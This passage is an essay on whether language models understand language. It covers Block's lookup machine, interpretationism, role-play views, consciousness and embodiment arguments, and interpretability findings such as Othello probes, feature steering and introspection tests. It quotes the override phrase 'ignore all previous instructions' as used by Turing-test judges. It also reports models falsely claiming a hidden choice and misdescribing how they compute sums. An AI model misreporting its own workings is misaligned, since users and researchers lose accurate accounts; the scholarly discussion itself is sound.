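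Interpretationists also ask what difference a further fact about understanding would make. If it affected what a system does, it would show up in our predictions of the system's behaviour, and if it had no effects, we could have no evidence that other people understand. *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?* takes this view, holding that statistics amount to understanding "in any falsifiable sense".

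Critics can reply that two students may give the same correct answers in an exam even though one worked them out and the other copied them. An interpretationist will say that a few more questions would expose the copier. In 1981, Block imagined a machine that no further question could expose, because somebody had already supplied it with an answer to every question.

### A machine that looks everything up

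Block imagined programmers writing down every sensible conversation up to a certain length. When the judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. It would pass a Turing test of that length, but Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster.

The table would be enormous. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the number of possible strings of 20 words is

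10,000²⁰ = (10⁴)²⁰ = 10⁸⁰

This is close to common estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. Most of these strings are nonsense, and the machine needs only the sensible ones, but their number also grows exponentially with length. If ten words made sense at each point, there would be 10²⁰ sensible strings of 20 words and 10¹⁰⁰ of 100 words. A five-minute chat can easily run to 100 words.

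So nobody could build the machine, and a language model can't be one, since even a trillion weights could store only a tiny part of the table. Millière and Buckner likewise say that models aren't literally machines of Block's kind, partly because they can memorise only a limited amount. Anything that does well in long, open conversations must produce its answers from something much more compact than a list of them. Good conversation is therefore evidence that a system has some general way of working out what to say, but that could be a large collection of shortcuts, which would also be much smaller than the table.

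But the size of the table doesn't help someone who claims that understanding is just correct behaviour. Defining a widow as a woman who wears black would be wrong even if every woman who wore black happened to have lost her husband, because a woman could wear black without having lost her husband. Likewise, if the machine would behave correctly without understanding anything, then understanding isn't just correct behaviour, whether or not the machine could exist.

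Dennett's standard doesn't obviously exclude Block's machine. Short of searching the table, the best way to predict its next line would be to ask what a sensible person would say. An interpretationist could therefore accept that the machine understands, and argue that our intuitions are unreliable about something so unlike anything we have met. Or she could say that the understanding belongs to the programmers, and that talking to the machine is like reading letters they wrote in advance. This seems more natural, but it depends on how the machine got its answers, so she would no longer be judging it by its behaviour alone.

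The philosopher David Chalmers (2025) argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* for explaining AI systems in terms of attitudes such as belief and desire, but he wants researchers to find these attitudes by studying a system's mechanisms as well as its behaviour.

### Does ChatGPT have beliefs and goals?

In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever call ChatGPT "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent—on par with humans" (quoted in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, 2026). They start from the everyday observation that ChatGPT answers questions and makes suggestions. Answering a question normally requires understanding it and knowing something relevant, and knowing something requires believing it. They conclude that ChatGPT understands, knows and believes things. They treat its behaviour as evidence of a mind rather than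 as what constitutes one, so Block's machine doesn't refute them.

The argument's weak point is the word "answers". A calculator answers the question "What is 7 × 8?" in one sense, but few people think it understands the question. If ChatGPT answers questions only in that sense, it doesn't follow that it understands them, and if answering requires more, a sceptic will deny that ChatGPT does it. Cappelen and Dever insist that people aren't speaking loosely when they say that ChatGPT answered them. But people say the same of calculators, so the argument needs to identify a difference between ChatGPT's answers and a calculator's, such as their range.

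In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (*Philosophy of AI*, 2026), Goldstein and Levinstein check whether language models satisfy existing theories of the mind. They focus on *folk psychology*, our everyday practice of explaining what people do by their beliefs, desires and intentions. Interpretationists define beliefs and desires in terms of each other. You want something when you are disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if your beliefs were true, and you believe something when you are disposed to act in ways that would get you what you want if it were true. On this view, a system that only stored accurate information wouldn't have beliefs, because its behaviour must also make sense as the pursuit of goals.

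Goldstein and Levinstein don't think it matters that chatbots act mainly by producing text, since a person who lived entirely through text could still have beliefs. They cite a study of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts the offer or leaves both with nothing. After responding to offers, the GPT-3 version of ChatGPT tended to be more generous when making them. It may have learned how an offer looks from the other side, but the earlier exchange was also in its input and might have changed its output in some simpler way.

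Coding agents provide better evidence. These systems break a task into parts, write and test code, and try something else when a test fails. A natural explanation is that the agent wants the program to work and believes that a certain line is causing the problem. Goldstein and Levinstein hesitate to accept this because users set the agent's goals, because each session starts afresh, and because the agent's behaviour reflects a patchwork of training and instructions that may not add up to a coherent set of desires. The first worry seems minor, since an employee can have goals that her manager gave her. The second is less serious for products that store notes between sessions, but the third is harder to answer.

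Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability the most serious threat to attributing beliefs and goals to a model. A small change in how a user words a question can produce very different behaviour, which makes it hard to attribute one set of beliefs to the model. One reply is that each conversation produces a separate agent, so an agent playing chess wants to win and has no interest in the poem another is writing. Another reply is that the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says things it doesn't believe. Either could be true, but if we can explain any inconsistency by inventing a new agent or a lie, the attributions no longer predict anything. To support them, we would have to say beforehand when the model will lie and what would make it stop. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that the evidence about goals is suggestive but not decisive.

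### Playing a part

Another explanation for the instability, offered by Shanahan and colleagues in 2023, is that a chatbot plays characters. GPT-4.5 played a 19-year-old in Jones and Bergen's study, but it could just as readily have played someone else. If we explain its words by what the 19-year-old believes, we may learn no more about the model's beliefs than we learn about an actor's beliefs from the lines of a play.

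Their example is the game of twenty questions. A person who plays honestly chooses an object at the start. A chatbot may say it has thought of something when it has chosen nothing. If the user regenerates the final answer, the chatbot may name a different object that fits all its earlier replies. This is a good reason not to take a chatbot's reports about itself at face value. But a model that writes private notes before it replies could choose an object and stick to it, so the example doesn't show that every model is only pretending to have something in mind.

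Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, treats our dealings with chatbots as make-believe. On such a view, the chatbot's character has beliefs in the way that Frodo has them in *The Lord of the Rings*. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* points out that a chatbot, unlike Frodo, responds to what we say. If a user mentions her son's allergy, for example, the chatbot can suggest a different dinner.

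Keeling and Street compare chatbots to two people playing Dungeons & Dragons, Roberta as a ruthless queen and Callum as a rambling bard. Callum can predict what the queen will say from her desire for order at court, so she seems to have a mind according to the intentional stance. But he can predict it just as well from Roberta's wish to keep the game going and her ideas about the queen. This explanation requires only the two players' minds, not the characters' as well, and it still works when somebody breaks character. So by the interpretationist's own standard, the queen has no mind of her own.

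Keeling and Street don't believe that a chatbot's model is a mind behind its character, as Roberta is behind the queen. They cite evidence that outside user-assistant conversations, a trained chatbot model behaves much like a base model, in ways that beliefs and desires don't help to explain. They also deny that the user imagines the character's mind, as the castaway in *Cast Away* does with a volleyball he calls Wilson. Two people predicting Wilson's moods would have no reason to agree, whereas two people predicting whether a chatbot will refuse a request can both check what it does and correct their views in the same way. Keeling and Street conclude that if interpretationism is true, it is plausible that the character itself has a mind. They don't argue that interpretationism is true, or that characters are conscious.

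Jones and Bergen's results are a problem for this conclusion. Judges were most accurate when they said something strange or typed commands such as "ignore all previous instructions". A real 19-year-old has no such instructions, so a judge who treated the witness as a system playing a part seems to have had an advantage over one who thought only about the 19-year-old's beliefs, much as Callum does better by thinking about Roberta. Keeling and Street could reply that another character is behind the 19-year-old, the helpful assistant that developers trained the model to play. This would save their view but imply that at least some characters, like the queen, have no minds of their own.

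### What are we talking to?

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers asks what a user is talking to. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) lists the candidates he considers: the model, the hardware that runs it, a virtual instance of it, and the thread of a conversation. To avoid assuming that the interlocutor has a mind, Chalmers speaks of *quasi-beliefs*. A system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as though it had the belief, whether or not it really does. An interpretationist would say that any system with the quasi-belief thereby has the belief.

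If users are talking to the model, meaning its weights, then they are all talking to the same thing. Suppose one user has told it that her son is allergic to peanuts, and another that he has no children. It is hard to say what the weights believe about "the user's son", since neither conversation has changed them.

The hardware is no better a candidate for the thing we talk to. The philosopher Jonathan Birch, whom Keeling and Street criticise, notes that a data centre in Vancouver might process one step of a conversation, and others in Virginia and Texas the next two. He concludes that the impression of a single companion is an illusion, because only the text carries over from step to step. Chalmers argues that a virtual thing can persist while the hardware changes. His example is an online shopping cart, which we don't usually consider an illusion just because several computers keep track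 of it. In the abstract of his Simons Foundation talk, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he says that we talk to virtual entities tied to the memory of a conversation.

Keeling and Street agree that a change of hardware doesn't matter. If a chatbot apologises more carefully because the user called it condescending an hour ago, an earlier state has affected a later one, much as a person's memories affect their later states. They think the character is what persists. The character can differ from the thread, because a user can ask the chatbot to play a pirate halfway through a conversation and a lawyer at the end. Philosophers who defended the "virtual mind" reply to Searle made a similar distinction between the characters in a video game and the console that runs them.

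The answer may depend on what we want to explain. The belief that one user's son can't eat peanuts exists only in her thread, while what the model has learned about peanuts is available in every thread. GPT-4.5 could presumably have explained how vaccines work, but it was playing a 19-year-old who didn't know much about the world. If the character is what understands, a few lines of prompt removed an understanding of vaccines that another prompt could restore. It seems simpler to say that the running model kept the ability and the character hid it, since this also predicts what would happen if a judge got the model to drop the act. The model could have that ability in every conversation without having a single set of desires that explains its behaviour in all of them.

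## Whether understanding requires consciousness, a body or needs

Even if a language model could do everything in conversation that a person can, and researchers had found every internal structure they hoped to find in it, some philosophers would still say that it understood nothing, because it had no experiences, no body, or nothing that mattered to it. Better test scores wouldn't change their minds, since they don't define understanding by what a system can do.

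### Could the state become conscious?

*Phenomenal consciousness* is the felt side of mental life, such as what it is like to taste coffee or have a headache. Searle's 1980 paper was about understanding, but he later said its conclusion was about consciousness and intentionality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the Chinese room doesn't directly support this change. Someone could hold that a program creates understanding without consciousness, or that a robot might be as conscious as a dog but understand no language.

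Searle gave a separate argument in 1990 for what he called the *connection principle*, which says that a state has original intentionality only if it is conscious or could become conscious. He began with the fact that we always think of a thing in some particular way. Lois Lane can believe that Superman flies without believing that Clark Kent does, although they are the same man. Searle called the way a state presents its object its *aspectual shape*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) gives a simplified version of the argument:

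1. All intentional states have an aspectual shape.
2. Only conscious states, and dispositions to have conscious states, have an aspectual shape.
3. So all intentional states are conscious or are dispositions to have conscious states.

You still believe the Eiffel Tower is in Paris when you are asleep. According to Searle, that belief is then only a state of your brain that can cause the conscious thought. If nothing in a language model can cause a conscious thought, his view implies that none of the model's states is about anything in its own right.

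The second premise is the questionable one. If a system has separate internal states for "Superman" and "Clark Kent", and each affects its behavior differently, the system seems to represent the same man in two ways. Searle thought that no unconscious facts of this kind could settle how a state presents its object. But Fodor and Lepore, in *What Is The Connection Principle?*, complain that he picks potential consciousness only because he can't think of anything else that would distinguish real intentionality from an imitation. They say he doesn't explain why relative humidity couldn't distinguish them instead.

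It is also unclear what "could become conscious" means. In many dialects of English, "finger" has a hard *g* that "singer" lacks. Speakers of these dialects who are told that "to bling" means to look under tables will pronounce "blinger" like "singer". They seem to be applying a rule that they can't bring to mind, and Searle denied that people mentally represent such rules. Yet he allowed that someone could want water even if a blockage always kept the desire from becoming conscious. Block thought Searle allowed this because the same brain state is conscious in other people. But then we can imagine people who are conscious of the pronunciation rule and have the same brain state as we do when we apply it. By Searle's reasoning, our use of the rule would be potentially conscious too, and the principle would exclude much less than he intended.

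González-Castán (1999), in *The Connection Principle and the Classificatory Scheme of Reality*, objects that Searle has no good reason to call a sleeping person's belief mental. If the belief is mental just because it can cause a conscious thought, we could equally call a seed an unconscious tree.

### Experience as the source of meaning

Horgan and Tienson (2002) argue more directly that thoughts are about things because of experience. If two people listen to the same speech and only one knows the language, they hear the same sounds but have very different experiences. Readers can try this on themselves with "Dogs dogs dog dog dogs", which seems like nonsense until they notice that "dog" can be a verb and that the sentence has the same structure as "Cats dogs chase catch mice". Horgan and Tienson conclude that a conscious thought has a felt character that can't be separated from its content.

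Horgan and Tienson then imagine a creature whose experiences match yours exactly throughout its life, although it may be only a brain in a vat. When you see a picture hanging crooked, it has the same experience. Both experiences are accurate only if a picture is there and is crooked, so both are about something. The creature can also wonder whether to cook meatloaf for dinner. It can't refer to Bill Clinton, because it has never had a connection with him, but it can have a thought that purports to be about such a person. They conclude that theories based on causes or functions, like the one on which a frog's nerve cells represent flies, miss the more basic kind of intentionality.

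Horgan and Tienson's view would also solve the problem that a thought can be interpreted in too many ways. Nothing about a person's behaviour or surroundings seems to settle whether she is thinking about rabbits or about collections of undetached rabbit parts. Horgan and Tienson say that it is obvious to her which she is thinking about, because the two thoughts feel different. If so, there might be nothing that settles what the states of a machine without experience are about.

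Some people look for these feelings and don't find them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a philosopher, Wilson, who had the thought that George Bush was president and noticed images and sounds from one of Bush's speeches. After a short break, he had the same thought again and noticed nothing distinctive. Bailey and Richards (2013) also doubt that experience determines the content of any thoughts that go beyond perception.

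Even if the argument works, it shows only that experience is enough for some intentionality, not that intentionality requires it. To rule out machines, one has to add that all other intentionality derives from experience. Many philosophers hold this, but they disagree about whose experience is needed. On Uriah Kriegel's version, unconscious states get their content from how an ideal interpreter would understand them, and the experiences belong to the interpreter. This seems to allow a machine with no experiences to have intentional states.

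### Meaning that people don't notice

Lyre treats experience and content as separate subjects and sees little reason to think that consciousness helps connect words with their meanings. He cites research on *semantic priming*, in which the meaning of one word affects how people respond to another, sometimes even when they are unaware of the first.

In a 1973 experiment, James Lackner and Merrill Garrett played different speech into each ear and asked people to follow only one. People could say little about the speech in the other ear beyond such things as whether the voice was male or female. Yet the content of that speech influenced how they understood ambiguous sentences in the ear they were following. Searle thought that such cases involve inattention rather than unconsciousness. He said that a driver whose mind is elsewhere must still be aware of the road, or the car would crash.

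That reply is harder to give when people can't detect the word at all. In 1998 Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and colleagues asked people whether a number was larger or smaller than five. Just beforehand, they flashed another number for 43 milliseconds between strings of random letters, which hid it so well that people couldn't reliably tell whether it was there. People still answered faster when the hidden number was on the same side of five as the visible one, even when one was a word and the other a digit.

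So meaning can apparently affect what someone does without her experiencing it. But this doesn't refute the connection principle, because she could have seen the number consciously if it had stayed on the screen longer. Fodor and Lepore note that the unconscious states psychologists study all belong to creatures that are conscious some of the time. Experiments on people therefore can't show what is possible for something that is never conscious.

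Another of Lyre's arguments does apply to machines. Philosophers who think there could be a "zombie", a being that behaves just like a person but feels nothing, usually say that experience makes no difference to behaviour. But we attribute content to states to explain behaviour, so a system that behaves as though its states had content when they have none is much harder to make sense of than a zombie. Block's imagined lookup table shows that such a system is possible in principle, but a language model isn't a lookup table.

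### Would consciousness be enough?

*Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models* (Krzanowski, 2025) argues that even a conscious language model might not mean anything by its words. Krzanowski imagines someone copying Egyptian hieroglyphs without being able to read them. The copier is conscious and draws the signs on purpose, but they mean something only to an Egyptologist.

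This shows that someone can be conscious and act purposefully without understanding the signs she produces. Horgan and Tienson can accept this, because they never claimed that just any experience is enough for understanding. They would say that the copier lacks the experience of reading the signs with understanding. Krzanowski thinks commitment to the truth is missing. On his view, someone who understands a claim is answerable to how things are and can recognise her own mistakes. He denies that training on human feedback gives a model this commitment, but he offers little argument against the view that such training can give the model's states the function of tracking facts.

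Probably no observation could settle whether understanding requires consciousness. Researchers would first have to find out which machines are conscious, and evidence that a model can monitor its own states doesn't establish this. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) allows that its results might indicate *access consciousness*, in which information is available for reasoning and report, but says that they don't directly bear on felt experience. Even if researchers could detect experience perfectly, they still wouldn't know whether machines without it understood anything. *Understanding without Consciousness* (2026) argues that language models have a genuine semantic intelligence without experience, and that we have to revise our inherited concept of understanding to acknowledge this. An opponent could accept everything it says about how models work and still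 refuse to revise the concept, in which case the disagreement is about what the word "understanding" should cover.

### Skills and a body

Hubert Dreyfus, Searle's colleague at Berkeley, criticised AI on different grounds in a 1965 report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, and the book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he rejected the assumption that understanding can be written down as explicit rules. He thought that much of our understanding depends on skills and on a background that we never put into words. For example, people know how close to stand to a friend or a stranger, but few could state a rule for it. Any rule would have exceptions for crowded trains, noisy parties and people with colds, and recognising those situations would take further rules.

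Dreyfus asked whether Schank's restaurant program could answer whether the waitress walked forwards or backwards to the table, or whether the customer ate with his mouth or his ear. Nobody had thought to put such facts in the script. If the program couldn't answer, he thought, its correct answers about the customer's hamburger began to look like tricks. People don't need a list of these facts, because they have bodies and have eaten meals.

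Language models avoid Dreyfus's objection as he first stated it. Nobody writes their rules, and a current chatbot can easily answer both questions about the restaurant. But Dreyfus also objected to neural networks, on the grounds that there are many ways to generalise from any set of examples and a network may not do it as we would. He retold a story, possibly apocryphal, about a network that seemed to have learned to pick out photographs of forests with tanks in them. It was actually responding to the light, because the photographs with tanks had been taken on a different kind of day. In 1988 Dreyfus and his brother Stuart argued that a network would generalise as people do only if it shared our sense of what is relevant, which would require human needs and emotions and a body that could be hurt.

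This is a prediction, so it can be tested. Models trained on text generalise in humanlike ways much more often than the argument implies, probably because people with bodies wrote the text and mentioned what was relevant to them. The models that recommended walking to the car wash made the kind of mistake Dreyfus expected, although many people gave the same answer. If a system without a body handled unfamiliar practical problems as reliably as people do, that would show that the ability doesn't require a body.

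But one can also say that being able to sit in a chair is part of understanding chairs. On this view, someone who could only talk about chairs would lack some of that understanding, however well she talked. No conversation could prove this wrong, but someone paralysed from birth can understand "chair" and "run", and it would be strange to say that she only seems to. If Horgan and Tienson are right about the brain in a vat, even a creature with no body could understand these words, as long as it had the experience of having a body. A defender who says that the brain only seems to understand is again deciding how to use the word "understand".

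### Something to lose

The philosopher John Haugeland wrote in 1979 that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". A driver who hears that the bridge ahead has collapsed grasps that she could die if she keeps going, and she cares about that. Haugeland thought that understanding ordinary language depends on this kind of concern, because much of what people say is about what they hope for, fear or are ashamed of.

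A 2026 version of the argument, by Weinberger, draws on the German philosopher Martin Heidegger. Heidegger held that we first encounter things through what we are trying to do. A hammer is for driving in nails, the nails are for holding a house together, and the house is for sheltering people, who care how their lives go. A language model can trace all these connections, but the hammer never matters to it because it doesn't need shelter.

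This would also explain why errors seem to matter for a frog in a way they don't for a model. A frog that keeps snapping at the wrong things goes hungry, but a chatbot isn't harmed when it gives the wrong capital of Australia, though the user may be.

Whether goals acquired in training answer the argument depends on what caring is. Coding agents seem to pursue goals, even if people chose those goals for them. Lin recommends using words such as "desire" of language models only for carefully specified functional roles. An agent's pursuit of a working program might fill such a role. Krzanowski would call this pursuit merely procedural, like the copier's aim of drawing the next hieroglyph. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that these systems have the forms of agency we sometimes attribute to them. It considers a theory on which a model's words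 can be about the world because of their function, but objects that the theory leaves open whether the model uses those words intentionally.

If caring is a lasting tendency to pursue something and to give up other things for it, researchers can test for it. They could check whether an agent protects the same goal in different conversations, and whether it notices threats to the goal that nobody has pointed out. An agent that passed would care in this sense. If caring has to be felt, then requiring it for understanding amounts to requiring consciousness, and no test of behaviour will settle whether an agent cares.

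A defender might instead mean that a system must have needs, as living things do. But a robot vacuum cleaner needs electricity and returns to its charger when it runs low, and it doesn't seem to understand the word "battery" any better than a chatbot does. A person can also understand a guide to income tax without caring about tax. Haugeland could reply that the guide's reader cares about other things, and couldn't have learned what debts and penalties are if nothing had ever mattered to her. That is a claim about how people learn, and a model may get much of the same understanding from the writing of people who do care. Someone who says this still wouldn't count as understanding, however well the model grasped the subject, has made needs part of the definition.

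## What has been found inside language models

Many arguments about machine understanding depend on what forms inside a network during training. If conceptual roles give words their meaning, a model needs internal states that work like inferences. If the whole Chinese room understands Chinese, something in it besides the man has to account for that. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* examine trained networks to find out what computations they perform.

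Researchers who look inside a language model find very long lists of numbers, so they need a standard for claiming that part of a list represents Texas or a plural noun. Millière and Buckner apply the same three tests as for the frog's nerve cells: whether that part carries information about the thing, whether the network uses the information, and whether the part can misrepresent the thing.

### Singular or plural?

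Suppose a model is about to choose the verb in "The keys to the cabinet ___". It should choose "are", because "keys" is plural, even though "cabinet" is nearer. To find out whether anything in the network represents the subject as plural, researchers can record its activity on many sentences and train a probe on the recordings. A simple probe calculates

w · x + b

where x is the list of activity, w is a list of weights that the probe learns, and b is a constant. A positive result means "plural" and a negative one means "singular". If the probe is usually right about sentences it wasn't trained on, the activity carries information about the subject.

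Probes can detect something other than what they are meant to detect. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested probes that seemed to detect whether a model represented a statement as true. The probes did worse than chance on negations of the same statements. They may have learned to detect something like a simple positive sentence of the kind found on Wikipedia.

The network may also carry information that it doesn't use. To test whether it uses information about grammatical number, researchers remove that information from the network's activity, leave the rest alone, and see whether the model starts to choose the wrong verb forms. Karim Lasri and colleagues did this in 2022, and the model's grammar got worse in the way they expected.

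Error is harder to test. Researchers can look for sentences in which the model wrongly gives a singular subject a plural verb. If the probe reads "plural" in those cases, and pushing the activity towards "singular" corrects the verb, then the network seems to have misrepresented the subject. But calling this a mistake assumes that the state is supposed to track the subject's number. Probes can't establish that without a theory of what gives a state its function, such as the one that appeals to training.

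### A board the network never saw

The best-known search for a representation of something other than grammar used the board game Othello. Two players place black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. One move can flip discs in several directions, so a list of past moves doesn't directly show who holds a square.

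In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model only on lists of moves, such as "E3, D3, C5". It learned to produce legal moves almost every time, even in games that began with C5. The researchers had excluded all of those games, a quarter of the possible games, from its training.

Li's team then trained probes to read whether each square was empty, black or white. Simple probes did badly, but probes that were themselves small neural networks got the error rate as low as 1.7%. This left room for doubt, because information that takes a powerful probe to extract may not be in a form the network itself can use. Neel Nanda and colleagues soon found that simple probes worked almost perfectly when trained to read whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of whether it was black or white.

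Both teams also tested whether the network used this information. When they changed its activity to represent a disc as having switched colour or disappeared, it produced moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz add that the probe directions for neighbouring squares lie close together and form a rough grid. They warn that the probing method may have produced some of this pattern, since Li's team found a weaker version in a control that used random projections of the moves.

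Millière and Buckner count this as a world model in a modest sense, because the network's states preserve the structure of the board and its success depends on them. Later work has confirmed the basic result but made the world model look less tidy. In 2025, Yifei Yuan and Anders Søgaard found similar board representations in larger and more recent language models. But a 2024 analysis found that the original network relies on many separate rules. One rule updates certain squares only when a player moves to A4 and particular neighbours are occupied. Some neurons track how far the game has progressed and favour moves to the edge late in the game. Nanda's team had already noticed that the network seemed to rely less on its board representation in the last few moves.

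Keyon Vafa and colleagues retrained such networks in 2025 to output the whole board. When a network got the board wrong, the wrong board often allowed exactly the same next moves as the right one. The network therefore seems to have kept what it needed to choose legal moves and lost some of the rest. There is also no evidence that it uses its representation of the board to try out several moves ahead, which some cognitive scientists would require of a world model.

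### Maps and robots

Othello is a closed world with fixed rules. In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark looked for representations of real places and dates in Llama 2, a family of text-trained models from Meta. They gave the models the names of places, historical figures and works of art, and trained simple probes to predict latitude, longitude and dates from the models' internal activity. The probes worked well on names they hadn't seen, but less well when the researchers held back whole countries, so the probes had probably learned part of the map themselves. Kim adds that changing the relevant neurons had systematic effects, which is some evidence that the models use this information. But a model could use a date to place a novel in the right decade and still be unable to work out whether two people could have met.

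In a 2024 study, Charles Jin and Martin Rinard trained a language model on short computer programs that move a robot around a grid. Researchers can calculate exactly what each line of such a program does. The training text showed the grid before and after each program ran, but none of the steps in between. As the model got better at writing programs, a probe got better at reading the robot's intermediate states from the model's activity.

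Jin and Rinard tested whether the model had merely stored the commands, leaving the probe to interpret them. They invented alternative meanings for the commands, so that "turn right" might mean "turn left", and trained new probes to read where the robot would be under those meanings. If the probes were doing the interpreting, the new ones should have done about as well as the original. They did worse, so the model's activity seems to have reflected what the commands really do. The experiment doesn't show that the model relied on this information when it wrote programs, because the researchers changed only what the probes were looking for, not the model's activity.

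### One concept, many descriptions

Probes find only what researchers think to look for. Another method assumes that a network stores far more features than it has neurons by representing them as slightly overlapping directions in its activity. Researchers train a second network, a *sparse autoencoder*, to rebuild a layer's activity from a few directions on a very long list. They then try to work out what each direction represents by looking at which texts activate it.

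Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic used this method in 2024 to find millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in pictures and in text, whether the text named the bridge in English or another language or only described it. Other bridges activated it weakly at most. Claude normally answered that it had no physical form when the researchers asked about it. When they held the feature at ten times its normal maximum, Claude answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

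So the feature carried information about the bridge, and the model used it. Later work has raised doubts about the method, though not about this intervention. Autoencoders sometimes split one concept across several features. In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues showed that autoencoders can produce interpretable features even from a network with random weights. A sensible-looking label is therefore weak evidence unless changing the feature has the effect expected from its label.

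In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how features affect one another in a later model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked it to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This looks like an inference in two steps. A direct path from Dallas to Austin also contributed to the original answer, and a model might learn such a path just because the two names often occur together.

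The researchers also asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Much of the processing was the same in all three languages, including features for smallness and for opposites, and it differed mainly near the start and end. However, these tracings describe a simplified stand-in for the network, and they gave the researchers a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

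### Words the model hasn't said

In July 2026, another Anthropic team reported a method for reading words that a model has available but may never output. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start by measuring how a small change in the middle of the network affects its last layer:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Here *h* is the vector for a token at some middle layer, and *h_final* is a vector at the last layer, for the same token or a later one. J is averaged over a thousand texts so that it reflects what the activity tends to lead the model to say across contexts. Multiplying *h* by J and converting the result to word scores gives a ranked list of words.

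For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list includes "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, swaps produced the intended answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

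Swapping the animals took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answers did, by about 17% of the network's depth. This suggests that the model represented the animal before the number, and that the animal swap did not work simply because the direction for "spider" contains some of the direction for "8". The Dallas result therefore seems to hold more widely, in newer models and with a different method.

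The team also tested whether one state could serve several purposes. They replaced "France" with "China" in the model's activity and asked about the country's capital, language and continent. The swap changed all three answers correctly, as we would expect if the state had something like a conceptual role. But in a larger test with countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled their strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for numbers.

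A model can do some things without using these words. Given a passage in Spanish and asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, the model named Gabriel García Márquez. After the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French", it named Victor Hugo, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model therefore used something different to write Spanish than to answer questions about it. When the researchers suppressed the most active of these words throughout the middle layers, the model could still classify the sentiment of a review, but its accuracy on questions like the one about the spider fell almost to zero.

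This separation would be odd in a person. A Spanish speaker who became convinced she was reading French would not usually keep writing good Spanish. The separation also makes it harder to say whether the model understands the passage, since different parts of the network can treat the same passage as being in different languages.

The method finds only concepts whose names are a single token long, and the researchers can't make sense of some of its lists. It also doesn't show how the words in a list relate to each other, so a list containing "dog", "man" and "bite" wouldn't show whether the dog bit the man or the man bit the dog. So far, most of the evidence comes from a company studying its own models, though *J-Space*, an outside explainer, reproduces a small example on an open model.

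### Can a model report its own states?

The same paper compares these words with a *global workspace*. According to a theory of the human mind, many specialised processes run separately, and we can report and reason with only the information that reaches a shared workspace. For example, a person can describe her plan to go shopping but not how her brain keeps her upright (Anthropic, *A global workspace in language models*, 2026). Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, whose experiment with hidden numbers showed that people can process meanings they aren't aware of, helped to develop the theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they say that the Anthropic paper changed partly in response to their questions.

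If models have something similar, they might be able to report some of their internal states. Lindsey tested this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), which Kim cited in discussing the Chinese room. He injected the pattern for a concept into a model's activity and asked whether the model noticed. Even the best model usually failed, but when it succeeded, it named the concept before the concept had appeared in its text, so it couldn't have found out by reading its own words.

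Gurnee and colleagues got correct reports in most trials with a version of the test. In one case they injected "lightning" while the model was reading the question, and it later named lightning as the thought it had detected. But they had started the model's reply with a claim to have detected something, so it only had to supply the word. This is evidence that an internal state can cause an accurate report, but it doesn't show that the model would notice the state without help.

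When the researchers asked models to describe their stream of consciousness, words such as "thinking" and "feeling" were often active inside them. Suppressing the most active words made the descriptions more mechanical but still fluent. The same thing happened when a model described what it was like for a person to open a letter from someone she hadn't heard from in years, so models may describe their own experience using the same resources they use for fiction. The paper takes no position on whether the models feel anything, and *J-Space* concludes that the results don't settle the question.

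### Adding without carrying

A model can also give a wrong account of how it reached an answer. Lindsey's team traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path estimated that the answer was about 92, while others worked out the last digit, 5, or the last two digits, 95. Together, they produced the answer 95. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in schools. It had apparently learned to add from examples of sums, but had learned to explain addition from people's explanations of it.

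Other studies from 2025 also found that models add by combining many rules of thumb, such as rules for working out whether the answer is odd or roughly how large it is. No single rule looks much like understanding addition, but together they can give correct answers to sums the model hasn't memorised, which a stored table could not do. However, someone who understands addition knows a method that works for numbers of any length, while a collection of rules may fail outside the range covered in training.

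A network can sometimes find a general method. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues trained a tiny network to add numbers that wrap around at 113, as the hours on a clock wrap around at 12. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, which wraps around to 13. The network first memorised its examples and later switched to a general method, a change called grokking. The researchers identified the method by studying the network's weights and switching off parts of the network.

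The network treats each number as an angle on a circle. It combines two angles using formulas such as

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

Going past a full turn leads back to the start, which takes care of the wrapping. The network then gives each possible answer *c* a score that depends on

cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

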